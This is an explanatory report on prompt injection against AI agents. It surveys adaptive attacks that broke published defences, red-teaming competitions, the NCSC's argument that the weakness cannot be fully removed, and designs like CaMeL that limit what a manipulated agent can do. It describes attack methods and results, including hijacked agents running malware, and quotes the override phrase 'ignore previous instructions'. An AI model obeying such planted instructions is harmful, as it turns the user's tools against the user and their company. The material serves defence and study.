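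Filters are easy to add but can block legitimate work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using AgentDojo, a test environment from ETH Zurich where agents carry out simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the ordinary tasks without a filter, and 39% with either the Protect AI or the PIGuard filter.

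Another detector, MELON, checks the agent's actions instead of the wording of the outside text. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise that text. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the outside text probably caused it.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, showed how much a test result can depend on the attacker. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection against agents. The institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. Its staff and specialists from the UK's AISI wrote new attacks for this model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back.

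The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker might not need detailed knowledge of the target system.

CAISI warned that an average success rate can hide the most serious risks. Across five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. It was much less likely to steal and delete files and then send a ransom demand, but a single success at that task would do far more damage than an unwanted email.

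Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied adaptive attacks more widely in October 2025. They chose 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original tests had reported success rates near zero. The new attacks all followed the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them, but the researchers used four kinds of attacker:

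- a gradient method, which uses the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for better results
- a search program, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts
- more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

They tested each defence only with the attackers they thought most likely to work. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences. The table gives the search program's results in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The program could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and a scenario counted as broken if one succeeded. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo.

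| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
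| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Training models to resist injections worked no better. The fixed attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained this way, in 5% of scenarios, and the search program succeeded in 96%.

In tests by Nasr and colleagues, spotlighting reduced the share of scenarios broken on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, so their conclusion that defences based on prompting, such as spotlighting, added no robustness is too strong. Some of the difference may be luck, because the search program's results vary between runs. The researchers also expected the program to break GPT-5 Mini too if it had a larger budget.

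The attacker in these tests also had advantages that a stranger who can only send emails would lack. For example, the search program received a filter's confidence score after each attempt against it. Security researchers give attackers such advantages on purpose, so that a defence does not depend on the attacker's ignorance. The results therefore show that a capable attacker can break these defences, but not how often this would happen to a real company.

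In the human competition, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% in one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode. The search program, however, broke 89% of scenarios with MELON in place. Its successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of only 20 queries, compared with 13 without a defence.

People were still the better attackers overall. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program broke 69%, while every scenario was broken by at least one person. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the program, and the best individual broke 75%.

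Nasr and colleagues still considered filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. They did not test designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because those designs would block injections in most of the scenarios. Such designs limit what a manipulated model can do without relying on the model to resist injection, but they make the agent somewhat less useful.

Later papers on defences have had to address adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses six of them. *RAISED* (2026) reports that an automated attacker made no progress against most of the combinations of model and defence it tried, but does not count this as a success. The attacker had never received a reward to learn from, so its failure was weak evidence of what a better attacker could do.

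### The public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, set up a larger contest with support from AISI and several AI developers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The models acted as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off.

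Every model failed some of the time, and 8,648 attacks succeeded in total. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, in about 12,000 attempts, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Participants knew more than most real attackers would, because they could see the conversation that led up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

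The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others, but none that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the models share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions, and they call for protection in the surrounding system as well as better training.

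More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more. CAISI, which had helped with the analysis, suggested in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons could help organisations choose a model. It added that its own tests had found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones.

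Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on a model from the company Reflection. Gray Swan also started a three-week bug bounty for injections against agents as companies run them. The bounty should show more about finished products than a test of the model alone.

### The case for making attacks rare and costly

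A defence can be useful even if it doesn't stop every attack. Wallace and colleagues compared their training to one layer of the web's protections, such as browser warnings about unsafe sites or spam filters that catch phishing emails. People still use email even though spam filters miss some messages. Similarly, training can make each injection less likely to work, a filter can catch familiar ones, and users can review risky actions before approving them. An attacker then needs more skill and more attempts, and may decide the result isn't worth the effort.

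The developers' recent results support this argument. Google's models have quickly become better at resisting attacks that people devised in the Gray Swan competition. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks they had collected, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. By October 2026 Google was reporting that less than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition worked on recent Gemini models, although the set of attacks may have changed. These attacks are fixed texts that worked on some earlier model, so Google's figure does not measure how well the new models resist an attacker who adapts to them.

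Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, and in September it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. Adaptive attacks on coding agents also succeeded less often. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the June system card, gives success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. It presents its headline figures without specifying whether extra safeguards were on.

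An earlier Anthropic system card, from February 2026, measured the effect of adding safeguards. VentureBeat reported that in one setting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without them. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model rarely failed when an injection came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Every CV would reach the recruitment agent as outside content. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish reliability across settings, a caution that also applies to injection tests.

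Training may also improve as developers automate the attacks used in it. Nasr and colleagues noted that in image recognition, training had given meaningful protection only when a program kept producing new attacks during training. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-Red, a method from the same year that does something similar for language models by setting an attacking model against the defending one.

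Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the low scores on the competition's attacks meant the problem was solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent had to resist a request for an unrelated action. In one, a tutoring assistant that had just booked a lesson received an instruction to record someone's blood pressure. Most of the requested actions were harmless, because the researchers wanted to know whether a model would respect the ranking of instructions even when nothing looked dangerous.

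The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and copied each other's best attempts. It had up to 320 attempts per scenario. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and defender, the defender withstood 150 attempts in 87 of the 100 scenarios, and all 320 in 66. Weaker attacking models broke few or none of the same scenarios in 150 attempts. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did far worse as defenders, and Argon broke at least 95 scenarios on each of them within 150 attempts.

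Better models can therefore make older defences less effective. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 73 scenarios when the attacking agents also ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 34 when they ran on Argon. A company that keeps the same model for a year may face stronger attackers by the end of it.

These tests ran without Google's filters and other protections outside the model. A model that records an irrelevant blood pressure reading might still refuse to send out a password. But the researchers pointed out that harmless steps can combine into a harmful one. A ransomware attack, for example, can consist of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, each a routine job on its own.

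In a separate test with Google's outer defences on, Kurakin and colleagues broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, using at most 25 queries each. The defences therefore left gaps, but the result can't show how much they would have helped Argon, because the attacker, goals and query limit all differed. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that developers should probably not rely on training alone. That conclusion doesn't address whether the weakness can be removed at all, a question the NCSC took up in December 2025.

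### What a low success rate means over many attempts

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

If a better model reduces the rate to 0.1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and needs about 1,000 attempts to get back to 63%. This reduction helps more when every attempt requires a convincing job application than when a program can send thousands of emails at almost no cost.

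Real attempts are not independent, partly because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. When CAISI repeated each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, success would have been practically certain, but some tasks usually worked and others kept failing. Similarly, in Anthropic's February results, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200, whereas ten independent attempts at 17.8% would succeed at least once about 86% of the time.

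Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker can use each failure to improve the next attempt. Argon's attacking agents broke 13 scenarios in their first 150 attempts. At that pace they would have broken about 28 after 320 attempts, but they broke 34. Chance may account for some of the difference, because there were only 100 scenarios.

Attempts on different companies are also linked. If two companies use the same model, an attack that works on one is more likely to work on the other, and some attacks in the competition also worked across different models. One good attack could therefore succeed against many companies at once, an outcome that would have a very low probability if the attempts were independent.

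Failed attempts can also expose an attacker. A company that notices several strange CVs from one address can block the sender before another arrives. AgentDojo tests don't include a defender who can do this, so their results may overstate the danger to a company that monitors its inbox. They are less likely to overstate the danger if nobody monitors the inbox, or if the attacker can practise on their own copy of the model and send only the CV that works.

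## December 2025: the NCSC's argument that the weakness cannot be removed

On 8 December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C wrote it for security professionals because he had noticed that many people with web application experience thought the two attacks were conceptually similar. He considered the comparison dangerous because developers who believe it may expect a complete fix, like the one for SQL injection, and he argued that prompt injection may never have one.

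### How a database separates data from commands

Suppose the recruitment company's website lets staff look up an applicant by name. A careless program builds the database command by pasting the typed name between two quotation marks:

```
SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE name = 'Smith';
```

If someone types `'; DELETE FROM applicants; --` instead of a name, the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE name = ''; DELETE FROM applicants; --';
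```

A database that accepts several commands at once runs the empty search and then deletes every applicant's record. The two dashes make the database ignore the leftover characters.

A parameterised query has a placeholder where the name would go:

```
SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE name = ?
```

The database works out the structure of this command, a single search, before it uses the name. It then only compares the typed text with the names in the table, so no wording can change the command. It finds no applicant called `'; DELETE FROM applicants; --` and returns nothing.

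### Why a language model has no equivalent

A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, and has no step that fixes the command before the data arrives. David C concluded that detecting attacks, training models to rank instructions and marking outside text as data are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't have.

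The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "approve" gets the same embedding in the company's instructions as in a CV. A calculation called attention then determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Standard attention depends on the tokens' content and position and has no separate term for their source. The role tags are tokens too, so the model has to learn what they mean from examples.

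Ye and colleagues measured how well four models had learned this. They placed identical web text inside different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tags' effect on a model's internal state. When they then put real users' messages inside tool-output tags, the classifier still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from a user, so the text's style had more influence than its tag.

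In another test, an agent had to summarise web pages that contained a request to upload a secret file. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when its internal state for the request least resembled its state for user text, and 70% of the time when the resemblance was strongest. These results support David C's account of the weakness, but the models tested were much smaller than the leading ones.

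### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C suggested that developers stop treating prompt injection as a form of code injection and think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

In the textbook case of a confused deputy, the deputy is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. It has permission to write to the company's billing file so that it can record what each user owes. A user without access to that file tells the compiler to save its output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The company can fix this by making the compiler use the user's permissions whenever it opens a file the user has named. This works because the compiler can identify which file names came from the user.

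A language model can't reliably keep track of this. When the recruitment agent calls the invitation tool, the cause may be the company's instructions, a line in the CV or both, and the call doesn't record which. David C therefore argued that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model will remain confusable.

### What the post does and does not claim

David C hedged this argument. He wrote about current models, and he thought it "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He wrote "I'd argue" before calling models inherently confusable. In the same sentence he said flatly that the risk can't be mitigated, but much of his post advises on reducing it, so he evidently meant that nobody can remove it completely.

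"Never totally mitigated" could mean three things. The first is that the weakness has not been fixed yet, which the attacks that still worked in tests during 2026 confirm. The second is that no developer will ever be able to guarantee that a model resists every injection, however well it performs in tests. The third is that attacks will keep succeeding often, whatever developers do.

David C argues that no defence can guarantee that prompt injection will fail. He does not deny that successful attacks can be made rare, and in Gray Swan's large competition only about 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. But a single success could still lead a company's agent to do serious damage, so his advice concentrates on limiting that damage.

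### The NCSC's advice

The post divides its advice into four groups, beginning with awareness. Developers need to know that the attack exists, and not all courses on building AI systems cover it. The people responsible for a system's risks also need to understand that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product or appliance can fully remove.

David C told developers to assume that an attacker who controls the text also controls the tools, so the worst outcome is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to them. He recommended deterministic safeguards that limit the system's actions, rather than relying only on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also liked a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A recruitment agent reading a stranger's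 CV would then have only the tools the company would give the stranger.

Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data, for instance with XML tags. David C warned against lists of forbidden phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also told readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk.

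The last group is monitoring. Companies should log enough to recognise suspicious activity, which may mean logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers will probably have to refine their attempts before one works, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack.

David C wrote that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. An agent that reads emails from strangers and can make large payments without approval would be an obvious example.

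### The forecast of a wave of breaches

The post ends with a warning based on the history of SQL injection. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few had protections. A decade of data leaks led to safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build generative AI into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection.

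It is too early to judge this forecast. SQL injection peaked at least ten years after it was first described, and prompt injection has been public only since 2022. Companies continue to find prompt injection flaws, such as the one Amazon fixed in Kiro Web in 2026. But an entry in a vulnerability catalogue shows that an attack was possible, not that anyone lost data, and a rising number of entries could also mean that researchers are looking harder. A count of confirmed data thefts that depended on a planted instruction would be better evidence.

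The forecast is also conditional. If companies follow the advice and no wave arrives, that would not prove David C wrong.

### Can developers build a boundary into the model?

Today's models lack this boundary, but it may still be possible to build one, and researchers were already trying when the post appeared. They assume that the application knows where each piece of text came from, as an email program does, and change the model so that this information enters its calculations directly.

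*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives instructions and data different embeddings by applying a fixed 90-degree rotation to the embedding of each data token. The word "approve" in a CV then has a different embedding from the same word in the company's instructions, and nothing the candidate writes can change that. The researchers trained six models on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections, but only from 45% to 36% on another.

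Zverev and colleagues tested whether the rotation was the cause by giving the injected text the embeddings normally used for instructions. The model then obeyed it almost twice as often. But their attacks did not adapt to the defence, and each test was a single exchange.

Other researchers have changed the attention calculation. Standard attention gives each earlier token a score *s* and a weight proportional to e^*s*. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) adds to the score a number *b* that depends on where the tokens came from, so the weight becomes proportional to e^(*s* + *b*). Text is sorted into four levels by source, which are the operator, the model's own output, the user and untrusted sources. When the model's output draws on untrusted text, *b* starts out strongly negative, so the weight is close to zero.

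On three sets of attacks unlike those in training, success rates were 0.05% or lower for all four models. When the researchers set *b* to zero in the trained models, the rates rose to between 12% and 98%, so their protection depended on this term. An attack designed with full access to one model's internals succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 51% on the unprotected version.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate text from untrusted sources as strongly as it suppresses attacks. If the company labels the whole CV untrusted, its recruitment agent can hardly use it. In the training examples, the researchers gave the untrusted label to the planted instruction and a higher level to the document around it. A company that receives a CV can't do this, because it doesn't know which line is the attack.

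Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, found a way to reduce this drawback. A model runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and some matter more than others for following instructions. Zhang and colleagues use the same values of *b* for every head, whereas Shilov and colleagues train separate values for each. The CV can then influence some heads while having little effect on others. The method adds only 46,080 parameters to a model with 70 billion.

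They tested it with attacking models that were trained by reinforcement learning and had access only to the target's responses. The table gives the highest success rate any of these attackers reached. SecAlign is a method that trains a model to follow the user's instruction over a planted one.

| Target model | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
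| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

A better attacker might do more damage than these results suggest. The attackers trained against the new defence succeeded so rarely that they had little to learn from, and attackers trained against SecAlign did slightly better. In a separate test on GPT-OSS-20B, an attacker with full access to the model's internals succeeded in half the cases, though it needed about three times as much computation as against the undefended model.

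The defended models kept most of their ability to do ordinary work. On one difficult exam with five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 67% with the defence and 68% without it. Shilov and colleagues also applied the rotation method from *ASIDE* to this model, which then completed only 10% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks because it rarely produced usable tool calls.

A limited boundary inside the model is therefore possible. The attacker can't forge the label, which is an improvement on role tags that a model may ignore. But the model still has to learn how to treat labelled text, and an attacker can search for text that it treats wrongly.

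Parameterised queries avoid this difficulty because a database can look up a name without understanding it. A recruitment agent has to understand a CV to score it, so a developer can't simply block the text's influence on the result. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026) reports that language models still lack a hard boundary between instructions and data.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

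Some researchers have tried to prove that no complete defence can exist. *LLM Censorship* (2023) summarises an early theorem of this kind, which states that if a model has any chance of producing misaligned output, some prompt will make its expected output as misaligned as an attacker likes. An attacker would still have to find that prompt and get it into the model's input.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, studied wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Give each prompt a risk score, and call it safe if the score is below a threshold. Bhatt and colleagues proved that a wrapper can't have all of these properties:

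- it leaves every safe prompt unchanged
- it makes similar changes to similar prompts
- everything it passes on is safe.

This is because safe prompts can get arbitrarily close to one exactly on the threshold. The wrapper leaves all safe prompts unchanged. Since it treats similar prompts alike, it must also leave the prompt on the threshold unchanged, and that prompt is not below the threshold.

A proof-checking program has verified the theorem, but the theorem covers few real defences. It excludes filters that block suspicious text outright, because they switch abruptly from passing text to rejecting it. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters and human review, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a different kind of model could resist injection. For the defences it does cover, the basic theorem guarantees only a borderline failure,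 and they need a further assumption to show that clearly unsafe prompts get through.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, address the models themselves. They ask whether a model's important decisions, such as calling a tool or refusing a request, can depend only on the meaning of untrusted text and never on how someone has encoded it. A request in plain English and the same request in Base64 should lead to the same decision. Their argument has three parts:

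1. Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same calculations. If a defence has to work out the source from the model's internal state, and both sources are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − *D*). *D* measures how far the states for the two sources differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap makes some errors unavoidable.
2. Untrusted text influences the model's decisions through attention. A model that gave it no weight could not use it.
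3. An attacker can encode the same meaning in a practically unlimited number of ways, but training covers only a finite number of them. Good behaviour on those examples does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention is impossible within such a model, but their argument supports only the weaker claim that nobody can guarantee it. A model may behave correctly on an encoding it never saw in training, even without a guarantee that it will. They also assume, rather than prove, that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the internal states that matter most.

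The property they study also differs from resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however the attacker encoded it, would satisfy their condition perfectly.

The theorem does not cover models that process instructions and data separately, models that strictly block attention between them, or systems in which an outside program decides which actions to allow. Pant and colleagues count *ASIDE* as an early example of the separation they call for. Its remaining failures show that a model can fall outside the theorem and still be vulnerable. The theorem sets no minimum success rate for attacks, so it does not rule out making them very rare. In the researchers' small experiment, both models refused all five attacks.

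### When the attacker lies instead of giving orders

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) both treat separating instructions from data as a research problem that may not have a solution. Even perfect separation would leave some attacks possible. The 2025 paper says that data can bias an agent's reasoning even if the agent follows no instruction in it. For example, a CV that falsely lists ten years of experience contains no instruction, but it may still get the candidate an interview.

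*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) builds a broader argument on such cases. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the agent has no way to check, it can't tell whether the statement is true. It will block genuine refunds if its rule is to reject all such claims, and pay fraudsters if its rule is to accept them. The researchers present this as an informal argument, not a proof.

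They tested it on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which in one version claimed that the email assistant already had authority to reply. Two injection filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In another experiment, automated attacks that manipulated the context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks.

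The researchers also gave the emails to two models whose user had asked only for a summary. An ordinary Llama model replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, and a version trained with SecAlign replied to 88%, but both replied almost as often to the neutral versions. The models mainly failed by doing more than the user had asked, and the false claims led them to do so only slightly more often.

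The agent faces this dilemma because it cannot check whether the refund was approved. If it could look up the approval in the company's records, it could pay the genuine refund and refuse the false one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore call for better ways to verify such claims.

### The comparison with people

Employees fall for false claims too, and companies still let them handle money. A forged email from the finance director might fool a payroll clerk, so her employer limits how much she can pay out alone and requires her to phone the director before she changes anyone's bank details. If these safeguards are good enough for a clerk, the lack of a guarantee against deception is not in itself a reason to keep language models out of similar work, provided their powers are limited too. David C's advice leads to much the same practical conclusion.

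But models can fail in ways that people don't. The clerk might believe a forged letter, but she wouldn't mistake it for her own thoughts. Ye and colleagues took forbidden requests and added text that imitated a model's own reasoning and gave an excuse for complying. Absurd excuses, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%).

An attacker can also rehearse on an exact copy of a publicly available model, which he can't do with the clerk. A company may therefore need to set tighter limits for a model than for a person in the same job.

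## 2025 to 2026: limiting what a manipulated model can do

Under the rule that David C quoted, a model drops to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. It can still follow a planted instruction, but it can then do only what the attacker could have done without the model.

The idea is older than language models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) relates it to the Biba model of 1977, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level and can't change anything at a higher level.

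A strict version of the rule would make many assistants useless. An assistant would lose nearly all its tools as soon as it opened a stranger's email, because a stranger can do little to a company beyond sending it email. Researchers have therefore designed agents in which only the part that reads the stranger's text loses its privileges.

### Three powers that let data leak

Suppose a sales manager has an assistant that reads her inbox, searches the company's private files and sends email from her account. She asks it to deal with her new messages. One comes from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction to collect the company's contracts. The attack takes three steps:

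1. The assistant reads the email, which brings the instruction into the model's input.
2. It searches the files and adds the contracts to the same input.
3. It emails them to an address the stranger has supplied.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar attack, in which an email tells an assistant to forward all its user's messages to a third party. Willison later called the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication "the lethal trifecta". The company can stop this attack by removing any one of the three, but only if it removes that one completely.

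| Power removed | Effect on the theft of contracts | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' emails | The instruction can't arrive by email | Planting it in a shared document or web page |
| Searching private files | The assistant has no contracts to send | Stealing other messages from the inbox, which is also private |
| Sending anything outside the company | The contracts stay inside | Giving the manager a false summary |

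Removing this assistant's ability to send messages is the most dependable choice, because the inbox holds private data. The company would have to block every way for data to leave, including images that load from outside addresses, which the EchoLeak attack used. The assistant could still draft replies for the manager to send. Letting it write only to colleagues would also keep the contracts within the company, but an attacker could use it to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous.

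The manager could also divide the work between two sessions. One would read strangers' emails and write drafts, and the other would search files and send documents without opening any untrusted text. The second session would need a fresh input and separate memory, or the stranger's instruction could carry over from the first.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the text

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It keeps all three powers in one system and builds on the design in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A planning model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

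That separation alone does not prevent every attack. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address instead. The planning model then sends the document to the attacker, even though the malicious instruction never reached it.

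CaMeL closes this gap by labelling data and setting rules for how it can be used. Suppose the sales manager asks her assistant to send a new customer the document that the customer requested in her last email.

**Planning.** The planning model sees the manager's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, along these lines:

```
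email = get_last_email(customer)
title = quarantined_model("Which document does she want?", email)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(recipient=customer, attachment=document)
```

The quarantined model reads the email and returns a title. A hidden instruction in the email can change the title, but it can't make this model call a tool. The program passes the title along as a variable, so the planning model doesn't see it.

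An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line and labels each value with its source and who may read it. The labels follow the data, so `title` counts as untrusted because it came from the email, as does anything derived from it. The document also has its own list of permitted readers.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against that tool's policy. The policy for sending email might require that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message. If the customer asked for a public price list, the interpreter allows the email. If a hidden instruction changed the document title to that of the last board meeting's minutes, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the manager to approve it.

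The policy check is a deterministic safeguard, so persuasive wording in the email has no effect on it. The email can still influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step that the planning model didn't write. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

### Results on AgentDojo, and the tasks lost

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. It needed nearly three times as many tokens. AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that neither was a failure of the design. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following a document that the attacker controlled. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word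 for word, and the test's automatic scoring wrongly counted this as obeying the attacker.

Later tests found losses much larger than seven percentage points. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 attempts with each model, about half as many as with the policies off. Many of the tasks required a flow of data that the policies prohibited.

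Their analysis also separates the contributions of the plan and the policies. The banking test has 144 task-and-attack combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would not normally contain, so fixing the plan in advance is usually enough. In the other 47, the plan already contains what the attacker needs, such as a payment, and only the labels and policies can stop the attack.

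Even in the easier group, a fixed plan failed twice when the policies were off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on the file's contents, so the attacker could choose the agent's actions.

These limits reduce an agent's usefulness further when it can't know the necessary steps in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) finds that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works. It adds 60 new tasks that all do, and that include helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. It compares CaMeL with two more flexible designs. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and can update during the task. DRIFT starts from a plan but uses a model to decide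 whether a departure from it is acceptable.

| Design | GPT-4o, tasks completed without attack | GPT-4o, attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed without attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53% | 38% | 52% | 21% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 1.7% | 25% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 0.8% | 37% | 1.1% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because the agent completed none of its tasks. MetaSecAlign, the version of Llama trained to resist injections, completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of the attacks against it succeeded. That seems a better trade-off, although Li and colleagues used a fixed attack, and MetaSecAlign had already failed against an adaptive one.

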